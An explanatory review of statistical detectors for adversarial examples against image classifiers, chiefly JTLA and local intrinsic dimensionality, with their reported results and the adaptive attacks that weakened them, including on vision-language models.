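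In *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) built JTLA (joint statistical testing across layers for anomalies), a detector that tests each layer separately and compares an input only with clean inputs of the same class. They called it ReBeL in an earlier version of the paper, *Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers By Joint Statistical Testing at the Layers* (2020).

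### The procedure

JTLA needs a trained network and a set of labelled clean images that the network did not train on. It needs no adversarial examples. It handles a new input as follows:

1. The network predicts a class, say "dog". JTLA records the input's representation at several layers, counting the image itself as layer 0. It compresses the larger representations with a linear projection that tries to keep neighbours close together. On CIFAR-10, one early layer shrinks from 65,536 numbers to 330.
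2. At each layer, it finds the k nearest clean images and counts how many carry each label. The rule for k is n^0.4, rounded up, which gives 37 for a reference set of 8,000 images.
3. It computes a test statistic that measures how far these counts differ from those of clean images that the network also labels "dog". It then does the same for every candidate true class, using clean images that really belong to that class. With ten classes, this gives 11 statistics per layer.
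4. It turns each statistic into a p-value, the share of clean images in the same group whose statistic is at least as large.
5. It combines the p-values from all layers into one number for the predicted class, q_pred, and one for each candidate true class c, q_c.
6. The suspicion score is the largest q_c among the classes the network did not predict, divided by q_pred. JTLA flags the input if this exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets on clean images to get the desired false positive rate.

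The ratio is based on a guess about how attacks work. An image of a ship altered so that the network labels it "dog" should look odd among images labelled "dog" but fairly normal among ships, so its score is high. A clean image of a dog has a large q_pred and a small q_c for every other class, so its score is low. An ordinary mistake by the network should score in between, because the image resembles both classes. For flagged inputs, JTLA can also replace the network's answer with the class that has the largest q_c.

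### The test at one layer

The statistic in step 3 comes from a standard test of whether a set of counts fits an expected pattern:

T = sum over classes i of k_i · log(k_i / (k · π_i))

k_i is the number of neighbours with label i, and π_i is the average share of neighbours with that label for clean images in the comparison group. In a made-up example with three classes, images labelled "dog" have on average 14 dogs, 5 cats and 1 ship among their 20 nearest neighbours at this layer.

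| Input labelled "dog" | Dog neighbours | Cat neighbours | Ship neighbours | Disagreeing | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical clean image | 14 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Altered ship | 14 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 10.8 |
| Image with unanimous neighbours | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.1 |

A plain count gives the first two inputs the same score. The statistic separates them because clean dog images often have cats among their neighbours but seldom ships. The six ships contribute 6 × log(6/1), or 10.8, and the 14 dogs contribute nothing because 14 is also the expected count.

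The last row shows that T grows with any departure from the average pattern, including too much agreement. This need not cause a false alarm, because the p-value depends on how often clean dog images reach the same T. If many of them have unanimous neighbours, 7.1 is an ordinary value. Raghuram and colleagues take p-values from the clean images partly because the textbook distribution for the test is unreliable when k is small.

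Conditioning on the predicted class helps even when the detector only counts disagreeing neighbours. Suppose the defender has 1,000 clean images labelled "dog" and 1,000 labelled "ship", and 450 of the dogs but only 10 of the ships have at least 6 disagreeing neighbours out of 20. An input with 6 disagreeing neighbours then has a p-value of 0.45 if the network labels it "dog" and 0.01 if the network labels it "ship". Pooling the classes, as DkNN does, gives 460/2,000 = 0.23 in both cases, so the detector misses the suspicious "ship".

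Some experiments support this. Raghuram and colleagues restricted the neighbours in Ma and colleagues' local intrinsic dimensionality detector to the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, this notably improved detection on three of the four attacks they tried and made little difference on PGD. The full label counts seem to matter less. When they replaced T with the plain share of neighbours outside the class, JTLA did about as well on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, except against their adaptive attack, where T was better. On MNIST the plain share was better, including against the adaptive attack.

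### Combining the layers

The main version of JTLA combines the p-values by Fisher's method, which takes their product, computed as a sum of logarithms. The altered ship again serves as an example, with two layers and invented p-values. In the early layer its neighbours are mostly ships, so its p-value is 0.001 as an image labelled "dog" and 0.4 as a true ship. In the late layer its neighbours are mostly dogs, and the p-values are 0.5 and 0.001. The products are 0.0005 for "dog" and 0.0004 for ship, so the score is 0.0004/0.0005 = 0.8.

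A clean dog might have p-values of 0.5 at both layers, for a product of 0.25. Its closest rival class, cat, might have 0.05 and 0.002, for a product of 0.0001. The score is 0.0001 / 0.25 = 0.0004, which is 1/2,000 of the altered ship's score. The altered image fits neither class well, but it fits ship nearly as well as the class the network chose.

JTLA also computes a p-value for every pair of layers, which is the chance that a clean image is at least as extreme at both. The eight layers used on CIFAR-10 form 28 pairs, so each comparison has 36 p-values, including the eight for single layers. Raghuram and colleagues recommend leaving the pairs out for deep networks, because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of layers.

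Fisher's method assumes independent tests, but these tests are dependent because they use layers of the same network and the pairs reuse the single-layer statistics. The product is therefore not a true p-value. This does not affect the false positive rate, because the defender sets the threshold on the final score. A second option, the harmonic mean, is better suited to dependent tests. The smallest values dominate it, so the harmonic mean of 0.001 and 0.5 is about 0.002. The researchers were surprised that it did no better than Fisher's method and sometimes slightly worse. A third option treats the statistics from all layers as a single point and computes one p-value from its distances to the nearest points from clean images.

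### Results against oblivious attackers

The experiments used MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-34 that reached 95.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Raghuram and colleagues divided each official test set into five parts, fitted the detector on four and tested it on the fifth, in rotation. They reported the partial AUC, which covers only false positive rates below 20% and is scaled so that a perfect detector scores 1. The results below are for PGD with a very small L∞ budget of 1/255 and for CW at κ = 0.

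| Version of JTLA | SVHN, PGD | SVHN, CW | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's method | 0.803 | 0.921 | 0.779 | 0.938 |
| Fisher's method, using only q_pred | 0.774 | 0.897 | 0.761 | 0.925 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.797 | 0.917 | 0.771 | 0.934 |
| One p-value for all layers | 0.784 | 0.904 | 0.752 | 0.930 |

Dropping the candidate true classes lowers performance by only one to three points, so most of the signal comes from how unusual the input looks for its predicted class. Performance varies much more between attacks than between versions of the test.

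The experiments compared JTLA with five other detectors. Two of them, the Mahalanobis detector and local intrinsic dimensionality, were trained on adversarial examples, which should have been an advantage. The other three, DkNN, Odds and Trust Score, needed only clean data. Odds adds noise to the input and examines how the logits respond, while Trust Score compares the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class with the distance to the nearest example of any other class. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, JTLA did best in nearly every case. Local intrinsic dimensionality did poorly in almost every test. The Mahalanobis detector did well in some tests and badly in others, such as the CW attack on SVHN.

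JTLA compared less favourably with other methods on MNIST. Odds and Trust Score matched or slightly beat it on CW and FGSM, and Odds was the best on PGD. Both use the network's final layers, where Raghuram and colleagues suspect that attacks on MNIST leave an obvious trace.

Training on bad examples did help with out-of-distribution inputs, such as house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier. The Mahalanobis detector was nearly perfect on these inputs, although its training outliers came from different classes than the test outliers. JTLA came second, ahead of DkNN and Trust Score. *p-DkNN* (2022) later applied hypothesis tests on hidden representations to the same problem.

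None of these figures is a detection rate at a low false positive rate, but in the 2020 version Raghuram and colleagues measured a useful substitute: the combined accuracy of the network and detector on CW images when JTLA replaced the network's answer on flagged inputs.

| Dataset | κ | JTLA, 0.5% false positives | JTLA, 2% false positives | DkNN, 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 47.6% | 52.7% | 19.5% |
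| CIFAR-10 | 14 | 25.2% | 28.4% | 8.6% |
| SVHN | 0 | 45.7% | 63.3% | 1.3% |
| SVHN | 14 | 39.2% | 56.2% | 1.6% |
| MNIST | 0 | 87.0% | 88.9% | 4.5% |
| MNIST | 14 | 84.9% | 86.7% | 4.9% |

Without a defence, the network classifies almost none of these images correctly. Nearly every correct answer must therefore come from an image that JTLA flagged and then corrected, so the accuracy is roughly a lower bound on the detection rate. On CIFAR-10 at κ = 0, JTLA detected at least about 48% of the attacks while flagging 0.5% of clean images. This is a respectable result for a detector trained without any attacks, but the bound drops by almost half when the attack is set to produce a larger lead.

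DkNN does far worse here than in Papernot and McDaniel's own CW tests, where the neighbours' labels decided the prediction for every input. In this comparison, accuracy changes with the false positive rate. This suggests that the neighbours' labels replaced the network's prediction only on flagged inputs, and that DkNN flagged very few inputs at such strict thresholds.

### The authors' adaptive attack

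Raghuram and colleagues also attacked their own detector. Their attacker knows the network's parameters and how the detector works, but perhaps not the threshold or the exact layers. The attack looks for a change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + λ · log N_c − λ · log N_c′,

where N_c is the number of neighbours from the true class c, added up over all layers, and N_c′ is the same for the target class c′, the network's second choice. Since true counts jump, each clean image instead contributes exp(−d²/σ²), where d is its distance from the input. The width σ is set separately at each layer so that the nearest k images supply most of the total. A search over λ then looks for the smallest change that succeeds.

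Raghuram and colleagues noted that on CIFAR-10, the version with Fisher's method outperformed all the other detectors, even though the attack targeted it. On SVHN, JTLA had a higher partial AUC than Odds against small changes, but Odds overtook it as the changes grew. On MNIST, the partial AUC of the Fisher version fell significantly as the changes grew, while the version with a single p-value for all layers beat every other method. The researchers' explanation is that the attack was optimised against the Fisher version and that larger changes are more likely to succeed. An attacker who expected the other version could presumably target that instead.

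The curves behind these results are cumulative. Each point is computed from the clean images and all adversarial images whose change is below a certain size. When the MNIST curve falls, the newly added images must therefore be harder to detect than the average of those before them, so images with the largest changes evaded JTLA more often than the curve suggests.

The attack also has two weaknesses that make the good results less convincing. First, it works on total counts, which is close to what DkNN measures. JTLA multiplies p-values from separate layers, so one very odd layer can trigger detection, and nothing in the attack's objective prevents that. Raghuram and colleagues derived a variant with a separate term for each layer, which would fit their detector better. Second, the search accepts an image once the combined final answer of the network and detector is wrong. An image that JTLA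 flags and then "corrects" to another wrong class meets this condition, so the search can settle on images that the detector has caught.

### An independent attack

In *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) tested JTLA with its authors' code. Their statistical indistinguishability attack (SIA) alters a batch of 250 images together. It pushes each image towards its target class and, at every layer, makes the batch's representations resemble those of natural images that the network assigns to the same classes. SIA measures this resemblance with the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel-based distance between two sets of points.

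Attacking a single layer was not enough to evade detection. When the attack targeted only the fifth layer, a test that examined 100 images at a time detected the batch just 3% of the time at that layer but 100% of the time at the fourteenth, which supports testing every layer. When the attack targeted all layers, the detection rate was at most 3% at each of them, and 97% of the images still fooled the network. A feature adversary that imitates one guide image has more trouble evading detection at every layer, since an image close to the guide at one layer may be far from it at another, whereas SIA can bring an image near different natural images at different layers.

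Kaya and colleagues then tested four detectors that judge one input at a time, on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50. They report partial AUC, scaled so that guessing gives 0.5, and the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of attacks, where guessing gives 95%.

| Detector | Partial AUC, PGD | Partial AUC, SIA | False positives, PGD | False positives, SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density (Feinman and colleagues) | 0.75 | 0.53 | 40% | 95% |
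| I-Defender, a density model of the embedding | 0.77 | 0.61 | 34% | 92% |
| Odds | 0.71 | 0.65 | 56% | 88% |
| JTLA | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83% | 90% |

SIA barely lowered JTLA's score because JTLA was already close to chance against PGD, the worst result of the four. But JTLA scored above 0.9 against DDN, which, like CW at κ = 0, looks for the smallest L2 change that flips the label. The PGD budget was 0.02, about five times the budget in the table of JTLA versions above, where PGD was already the harder attack.

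As with DkNN, this is probably because PGD continues past the boundary until most of the neighbours have the wrong label. If so, an attacker can get past JTLA without knowing about it, simply by continuing after the label has changed. SIA was not designed for JTLA and does not use its label counts or score, so an attack that used them would probably do even better.

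## Local intrinsic dimensionality: the detector, its results and its failure

Unlike DkNN and JTLA, which depend on the labels of an input's neighbours, a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) uses only the distances to them. LID measures how fast the number of neighbours grows as the search widens around a point. In 2018, Ma and colleagues reported that this growth is faster around adversarial inputs than around clean ones, and that a simple detector built on it beat Feinman and colleagues' scores on every attack Ma's group tried. Later that year, two other groups found that the detector missed most adversarial examples once the attacker raised the attack confidence κ.

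### Measuring dimension from distances

Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8. An m-dimensional ball grows by a factor of 2^m, so the dimension follows from two radii and the two volumes:

m = ln(V₂ / V₁) / ln(r₂ / r₁)

For the disc this gives ln 4 / ln 2 = 2, and for the ball ln 8 / ln 2 = 3.

A count of data points can stand in for volume. Suppose a point has 10 others within a distance of 1 and 40 within a distance of 2. Doubling the radius quadruples the count, so the data around the point look two-dimensional, like dots on a sheet of paper. This holds even if each point is a list of 500 numbers and the sheet curls through a 500-dimensional space. If 320 points lay within a distance of 2 instead, the formula would give a dimension of 5.

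The formal definition replaces the count with a probability. Let F(r) be the chance that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance r of x. If the radius grows by a small fraction ε, the formula above becomes ln(F((1 + ε)r) / F(r)) / ln(1 + ε). As ε shrinks towards zero, this approaches

LID(r) = r · F′(r) / F(r),

where F′(r) is the rate at which F rises with distance. In other words, LID is the percentage by which the number of neighbours grows when the radius grows by 1%. If F(r) = c · r^m, then F′(r) = c · m · r^(m−1), and the expression equals m at every radius. Real data follow no such neat law, so the value changes with r and need not be a whole number. The LID of the point x is the limit as r shrinks to zero.

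Nobody knows F for real images, so one has to estimate LID from a limited number of neighbours. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the smallest and largest values in a sample, gives reason to expect F to follow a power law very close to x. Let r_1 to r_k be the distances to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order. Under a power law with exponent m, the share of these neighbours closer than r is about (r / r_k)^m. The value of m that makes the observed distances most probable is the maximum-likelihood estimate:

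LID(x) ≈ −1 / [(1/k) · sum over i of ln(r_i / r_k)]

Two sets of four neighbours show how it behaves.

| Distances | ln(r_i / r_4) | Average | Estimated LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.386, −0.693, −0.288, 0 | −0.592 | 1.7 |
| 3.4, 3.6, 3.8, 4.0 | −0.163, −0.105, −0.051, 0 | −0.080 | 12.5 |

In the first row, the neighbours are spread out from near to far, much as they would be on a sheet. In the second, four neighbours lie at almost the same distance from the point, with none closer. High-dimensional spaces look like this because most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. In 12 dimensions, the outer 15% of the radius contains 86% of the volume.

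The estimate uses only the ratios between distances. Neighbours at 10, 20, 30 and 40 also give 1.7, and neighbours at 0.034, 0.036, 0.038 and 0.040 also give 12.5. LID therefore doesn't register whether an input lies close to the data or far from it, which is what a kernel density measures. Ma and colleagues saw this as a strength. They drew two points that each had 50 neighbours nearby, with the same average distance to them (0.19) and the same kernel density (0.92). The estimated LID was 1.53 for one and 4.36 for the other. (A later variant, multiLID, keeps the k logarithms separate instead of averaging them.)

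### Why adversarial inputs should score high

The argument begins with the common assumption that natural images of one kind lie on a thin, curved surface inside the much larger space of all possible images. The LID of a clean image is then the dimension of that surface. An attacker can change every pixel, so the altered image can leave the surface in very many directions. It probably ends up just beside the surface, in a region with many more dimensions.

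A detector cannot measure that region directly, since it has only clean images to use as neighbours. Ma and colleagues therefore added the argument that some of an altered image's neighbours should come from its original surface, because the image is still close to it. But if nearly all of them did, the network would probably have classified the image correctly. The rest must come from other surfaces, and points from several surfaces together span more dimensions than points from one, so the estimate should rise.

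If the first argument were complete, noisy images would also have a high LID, because random noise changes every pixel too. But when Ma and colleagues measured LID at the softmax layer of their CIFAR-10 network, noisy images scored almost the same as clean ones. The network seems to cancel most random changes, so leaving the surface is not enough to raise the score.

The argument about neighbours is also incomplete, because it covers only altered images whose neighbours come mostly from the original class or from a mixture of classes. An attacker could push an image so far that nearly all its neighbours come from the wrong class. The image would then have about the same LID as an ordinary member of that class.

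### The detector

Unlike DkNN and JTLA, the LID detector has to learn from adversarial examples. Ma and colleagues trained it as follows:

1. They took a batch of 100 clean images and made two copies of each. An attack altered one copy, and random noise of the same overall size altered the other. For JSMA, which changes only some of the pixels, they set an equal number of randomly chosen pixels to their minimum or maximum value.
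2. They ran all the images through the network and recorded the output of every layer, counting pooling, dropout and softmax as layers. Their CIFAR-10 network had 26 in this sense, including the input.
3. At each layer, they found every image's k nearest neighbours among the 100 clean images, using Euclidean distance, and computed the LID estimate. Cross-validation chose k = 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and k = 30 for SVHN. Each image ended up as a list of LID estimates, one per layer.
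4. They trained a logistic regression on these lists, with the adversarial images as positives and both the clean and the noisy images as negatives.

To test a new input, the detector draws a batch of clean training images, computes the input's LID at each layer and applies the regression to those values. Because its negative training examples include noisy images, it learns not to flag an image merely because the pixels have been altered.

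Searching a batch of 100 images takes far less computation than searching a whole training set, as DkNN does. Estimates from so few points are unstable, but Ma and colleagues argued that the regression makes up for this by learning from many estimates. Batches of 1,000 gave a higher peak AUC.

A small batch also affects what the score measures. With ten classes, a batch of 100 contains about ten images of each, so the 20 nearest neighbours of any image, clean or adversarial, must include about ten from other classes. The estimate therefore largely reflects how much closer an image is to its own class than to the others.

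The choice of reference images may also affect the reported results. The algorithm compares each altered image with the batch it came from, which includes the unaltered original. A deployed detector would not have the original. The noisy copies are also compared with their originals, but a clean image cannot count as its own neighbour, so the comparison treats clean and altered images differently.

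### Results, and how they transferred

Ma and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack and tested it on new images altered by the same attack. Their networks classified 99.29% of clean images correctly on MNIST, 84.56% on CIFAR-10 and 92.18% on SVHN. The table gives the AUC of LID and of Feinman and colleagues' combination of kernel density and dropout uncertainty.

| Dataset | Score | FGM | BIM-a | BIM-b | JSMA | CW |
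|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Density and dropout | 82.43% | 99.20% | 98.81% | 90.12% | 95.35% |
| MNIST | LID | 96.89% | 99.60% | 99.83% | 92.24% | 99.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | Density and dropout | 70.40% | 81.33% | 98.90% | 88.91% | 93.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 82.38% | 82.51% | 99.78% | 95.87% | 98.94% |
| SVHN | Density and dropout | 86.86% | 83.63% | 99.52% | 93.19% | 90.66% |
| SVHN | LID | 97.61% | 87.55% | 99.72% | 95.07% | 97.60% |

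LID did better in all 15 comparisons, by 0.2 to 14 points. On CIFAR-10 it was strongest against BIM-b and CW and weakest against FGM, the simplest attack. The LID of CW's adversarial images was hard to tell from that of other images in the convolutional layers, became distinguishable in the fully connected layers, and was clearly different at the softmax layer.

A defender will seldom know which attack to expect, so Ma and colleagues also trained a detector on FGM alone and tested it on the other attacks. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 82.30% on BIM-a, 91.61% on BIM-b, 89.93% on JSMA and 93.32% on CW. The detector did better on the last three than on FGM itself. They took this as a sign that different attacks lead to regions with similar dimensions. But a detector based on kernel density transferred almost as well to CW, with an AUC of 91.22%, so this kind of transfer is not unique to LID.

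Lee and colleagues got weaker results when they used LID as a baseline for their Mahalanobis detector, testing it on a ResNet and a DenseNet that were deeper than Ma and colleagues' networks. On CIFAR-10, the AUC against FGSM rose to 99.69% on the ResNet and 98.20% on the DenseNet, but the AUC against CW was only 82.23% and 80.05%, which reversed the earlier order of difficulty. A detector trained on FGSM reached 77.53% against CW on the ResNet and 71.50% on the DenseNet. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the ResNet version of this detector reached 55.82% against BIM, which is close to guessing.

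In the same experiments, the Mahalanobis detector scored 95.84% against CW on the CIFAR-10 ResNet. Lee and colleagues' introduction gives 95.8% as the detection rate at 5% false positives, but their results table lists it as an AUC, which is probably correct.

### The adaptive attack that failed

Ma and colleagues offered LID as a way to characterise adversarial regions, not as a defence. They described their detector as a baseline, ran the attacks with default settings and left the effect of attack confidence to future work. They claimed robustness only to the ordinary, low-confidence version of CW. But they did test whether an attacker could deliberately avoid a high LID.

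They followed the approach that Carlini and Wagner had used to defeat the kernel density, and added a penalty to the CW objective. The attack searched for an image x′ that minimised

‖x − x′‖² + α · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ(LID(x′))),

where the first penalty ℓ(x′) pushes the network towards a wrong answer and the second pushes down the LID at the layer just before softmax. A binary search chose α between 0.001 and 1,000,000. They ran the attack on 1,000 clean images from each dataset.

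When the detector used only the layer where the attack was trying to lower the LID, the attack failed on 100% of MNIST images, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images. When the detector used every layer, the attack failed on all images, though it was still trying to lower the LID at only one layer. Ma and colleagues concluded that adding LID to the attacker's objective does not make detection harder, whereas adding kernel density had.

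Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, drew a different conclusion from the same figures. The CW attack sets no limit on the size of the change, so an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with a real photograph of a dog, which the network would label "dog" and the detector would usually accept. A solution therefore exists for practically every image, so if an attack fails to find one, its search has become stuck.

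They traced the problem to the choice of neighbours. Once the k nearest neighbours are fixed, the LID estimate is a smooth function of the input. But its gradient accounts only for the current neighbours, and moving the input can change which images are nearest.

In the example with neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4.0, suppose a fifth image lies at 4.05. According to the gradient, moving the fourth neighbour farther away would lower the estimate. If it moved to 5.0 and the other three distances stayed the same, the formula would give about 4.0 instead of 12.5. But once the fourth image moves beyond 4.05, the fifth replaces it as the fourth neighbour and the estimate is 11.2, so the search has used some of its budget for only a small reduction.

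The kernel density caused no such trouble because it sums a smooth contribution from every training example, with no cut-off at the kth neighbour. Athalye and colleagues found that when they penalised a high LID, gradient methods produced images that either did not fool the network or were still detected. The attack's failure was therefore evidence of a weak search and a poor measure of the detector's strength.

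### High-confidence examples made without regard to the detector

Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector instead of repairing the adaptive attack. They generated high-confidence adversarial examples for the undefended CIFAR-10 network, minimising the L∞ size of the change. They obtained a detector that Ma and colleagues had trained on CW examples, and trained another themselves on FGSM examples.

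An oblivious attack, one not designed to evade the detector, cut the network's accuracy to 2% within an L∞ budget of 0.015, which is less than 4 of the 256 brightness levels. The detector flagged 3% of the adversarial images and 2% of the unaltered test images, barely better than flagging images at random.

The summary table in the same paper lists LID's accuracy as 5% at a budget of 0.031. The two figures may describe the same result. An attack that stays within 0.015 also stays within 0.031, and 2% classified correctly plus about 3% flagged makes 5% if flagged images count as successes for the defence.

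Athalye and colleagues concluded that LID is not an adequate defence. They also questioned whether a high LID is a basic property of adversarial examples or only a by-product of certain attacks.

### Training the detector on stronger examples

The detectors in that experiment had learned from low-confidence CW or from FGSM, so a detector trained on high-confidence examples might still recognise them. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested this with the networks and detector settings that Ma and colleagues had released. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset and trained each detector on the same attack at the same κ as the test images, an advantage a real defender would rarely have.

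They used two attacks, CW and the elastic-net attack EAD. Each cell below gives the share of adversarial images detected, with the AUC in brackets.

| κ | CW, CIFAR-10 | EAD, CIFAR-10 | CW, MNIST | EAD, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% (99.1%) | 43% (82.2%) | 59% (89.2%) | 60% (87.9%) |
| 10 | 65% (93.9%) | 60% (92.3%) | 54% (86.0%) | 54% (84.5%) |
| 20 | 43% (83.2%) | 47% (87.1%) | 37% (78.6%) | 36% (79.0%) |
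| 30 | 43% (82.9%) | 44% (82.9%) | 31% (77.8%) | 35% (78.2%) |
| 40 | 40% (82.9%) | 41% (82.9%) | 49% (81.9%) | 46% (82.0%) |

On CIFAR-10, the detection rate for CW fell from 89% at κ = 0 to 43% at κ = 20 and then levelled off. The AUC stayed near 83%, so LID still carried some information about these images when the detector had trained on similar ones. It did worse against the attack by Athalye and colleagues. But 83% is a poor AUC for a practical detector. If the scores of clean and adversarial images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 83% means catching about 16% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Lu and colleagues do not report the false positive rates for their detection rates.

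EAD was harder to detect than CW on CIFAR-10 at κ = 0, but not on MNIST, and by κ = 10 the gap on CIFAR-10 had nearly closed. Part of the difference came from how EAD chooses which image to keep from the many successful ones it finds during its search. Keeping the image with the smallest combined L1 and L2 change, as in the table, gave a detection rate of 43% at κ = 0, while keeping the one with the smallest L1 change gave 65%. Such a large difference from a small choice in the attack means the detector is measuring something quite specific to the attack.

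On MNIST, Lu and colleagues measured an AUC of 89.2% against CW at κ = 0, compared with 99.24% in the original paper. This gap is unexplained. The two results agree on CIFAR-10.

A defender who does not know the attacker's κ could train on several values at once. Lu and colleagues trained the detector on a mixture of all five, and on CIFAR-10 it then caught between 42% and 45% of the adversarial images at every κ for both attacks. Detection fell mostly at low confidence, where the rate for CW dropped from 89% to 45%. At κ = 20 and above, rates changed by about one percentage point either way, so the claim by Lu and colleagues that this training ruins the detector holds mainly at low confidence.

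### Transferred examples

Lu and colleagues also tested transfer attacks, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples on one network and uses them against another. They made the images on other networks of similar accuracy and tested them on a detector trained on the target network with the same attack and κ. On CIFAR-10, it detected only 1% of CW images at κ = 0 and 18% at κ = 40.

These low rates matter less than they seem to, because most of the images did not fool the network, and letting such images through does little harm. Without any detector, the CIFAR-10 target correctly classified 96% of the κ = 0 images and 84% of the κ = 40 images.

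The published figures also include the share of images that the network classified correctly after detection, which appears to leave out those the detector flagged. From this share we can work out how often the detector flagged images that fooled the network. At κ = 40, about 16% of the CW images fooled the CIFAR-10 network, and the detector flagged some 38% of those. It caught 40% when the attacker worked on the target network directly, so transfer itself seems to have made little difference to detection at that setting.

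The results on MNIST are more serious. At κ = 40, 95% of the transferred CW images and 98% of the EAD images fooled the target network. The detector caught about a third of these, so roughly 61% of all the CW images and 68% of all the EAD images fooled the network and went undetected. The attacker needed no access to the target network.

### Why confident examples may look ordinary

These experiments do not establish why a higher κ lowers LID. A plausible inference is that a high-confidence adversarial example has neighbours like those of a real member of the wrong class.

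The softmax layer shows how this could work. Suppose a batch of 100 contains ten images from each class, and the network gives each image a probability of nearly 1 for its own class. A clean image of a dog then has ten close neighbours, the dogs in the batch, at a distance of about 0.01. Its next ten neighbours come from other classes, at a distance of about 1.41. With k = 20, the estimated LID is 0.4.

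When an attacker alters an image of a cat with CW at κ = 0, the attack stops as soon as "dog" is as probable as "cat", so each class has a probability of about 0.5. The image is then about 0.71 from every cat and every dog in the batch. If the distances to its 20 nearest neighbours are spread evenly between 0.70 and 0.71, the LID estimate is about 140. With a higher κ, "dog" has a probability close to 1, so the altered cat has the same distances to its neighbours as a clean dog and the same LID of 0.4.

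This would explain why Ma and colleagues got their clearest signal from the softmax layer, but it cannot be the whole explanation. At κ = 10, the wrong class already has a probability above 99.9%, yet the detector still caught 65% of CW images on CIFAR-10. Some of the signal must come from earlier layers and fade more slowly.

Other research makes it plausible that adversarial examples can look ordinary in the earlier layers too. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared representations in the last convolutional layer and found that the great majority of adversarial images lay closer to real images of the target class than those real images typically lie to one another. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) found that it is easy to make feature adversaries, which are inputs with nearly the same embedding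 as a different real image. Such an input also has nearly the same LID as that image at the embedding layer.

But LID detected BIM-b almost perfectly, even though that attack also goes well past the boundary. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) suggests a reason. Most standard attacks produce examples that are either abnormally close to the decision boundary, as with CW, or classified with abnormally high confidence, as with PGD. Both kinds are easy to detect, but an attacker who knows this can aim for the same confidence as a clean image. On this view, LID detects inputs at the two extremes and misses those between them.

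*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), an independent review that re-tested eight detectors in the same set-up, found results consistent with this. It trained and tested LID on one attack at a time and reported false positive rates. It also rebuilt the high-confidence attack of Athalye and colleagues. Its CIFAR-10 results are below, and the number after each attack is its L∞ budget in brightness levels out of 255.

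| Attack | Detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| BIM, 16 | 98.55% | 0.44% |
| PGD, 16 | 99.22% | 0.26% |
| CW, L∞ version | 64.52% | 20.58% |
| High-confidence CW, 8 | 44.59% | 15.01% |
| High-confidence CW, 16 | 65.46% | 19.25% |

The detector is excellent against attacks that push images far past the decision boundary. Against the high-confidence attack, it flags 15% to 19% of clean images and misses a third to a half of the adversarial ones. It did better than in Athalye and colleagues' test because it was trained on the attack, but it is still unusable at any reasonable false positive rate.

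The near-perfect results are also fragile. The review repeated the attacks on a surrogate, a copy of the classifier that differed only by an added dropout layer, and tested the already trained detector on the resulting images. Detection of BIM fell from 98.55% to 1.32%, and detection of PGD from 99.22% to 0.84%. The extreme activations that had made these images detectable were probably specific to the network used to make them.

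### The same score on newer models

LID is still used as a warning sign. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) describes adversarial samples as having abnormally high LID, and measures it layer by layer in two speech models, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0.

The most extensive recent test is on vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested LID, the average distance to the nearest neighbours, the Mahalanobis distance and kernel density. They applied these scores to CLIP and to two models, ALBEF and TCL, that also merge the image and the text in a shared set of layers. Their LID detector closely follows the 2018 one, with one estimate per layer and a logistic regression trained on adversarial examples.

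The LID score often detected ordinary attacks almost perfectly. On a ResNet-based version of CLIP, it had an AUC of at least 99.3% on all five classification datasets, at an L∞ budget of 8/255. On ALBEF, the AUC ranged from 78.77% to 100%, and was lowest when the attack targeted the merged representation on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues then added LID to the attacker's objective. The task was to match photographs with captions from two standard datasets, Flickr30k and COCO. Each cell gives the LID detector's AUC before and after the attacker targeted it.

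| Model and target of the attack | Flickr30k | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet), image | 98.45% → 83.81% | 99.54% → 93.14% |
| CLIP (transformer), image | 99.37% → 31.56% | 99.98% → 83.82% |
| ALBEF, image | 94.99% → 71.78% | 91.80% → 89.86% |
| ALBEF, merged representation | 74.26% → 89.83% | 79.85% → 92.31% |
| TCL, image | 90.88% → 77.15% | 89.32% → 88.70% |
| TCL, merged representation | 84.72% → 91.83% | 83.95% → 94.64% |

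They concluded that the LID detector still discriminates well under attack, but the results in the table do not support this for every model. On the transformer version of CLIP, the detector's AUC on Flickr30k fell to 31.56%, which is worse than guessing.

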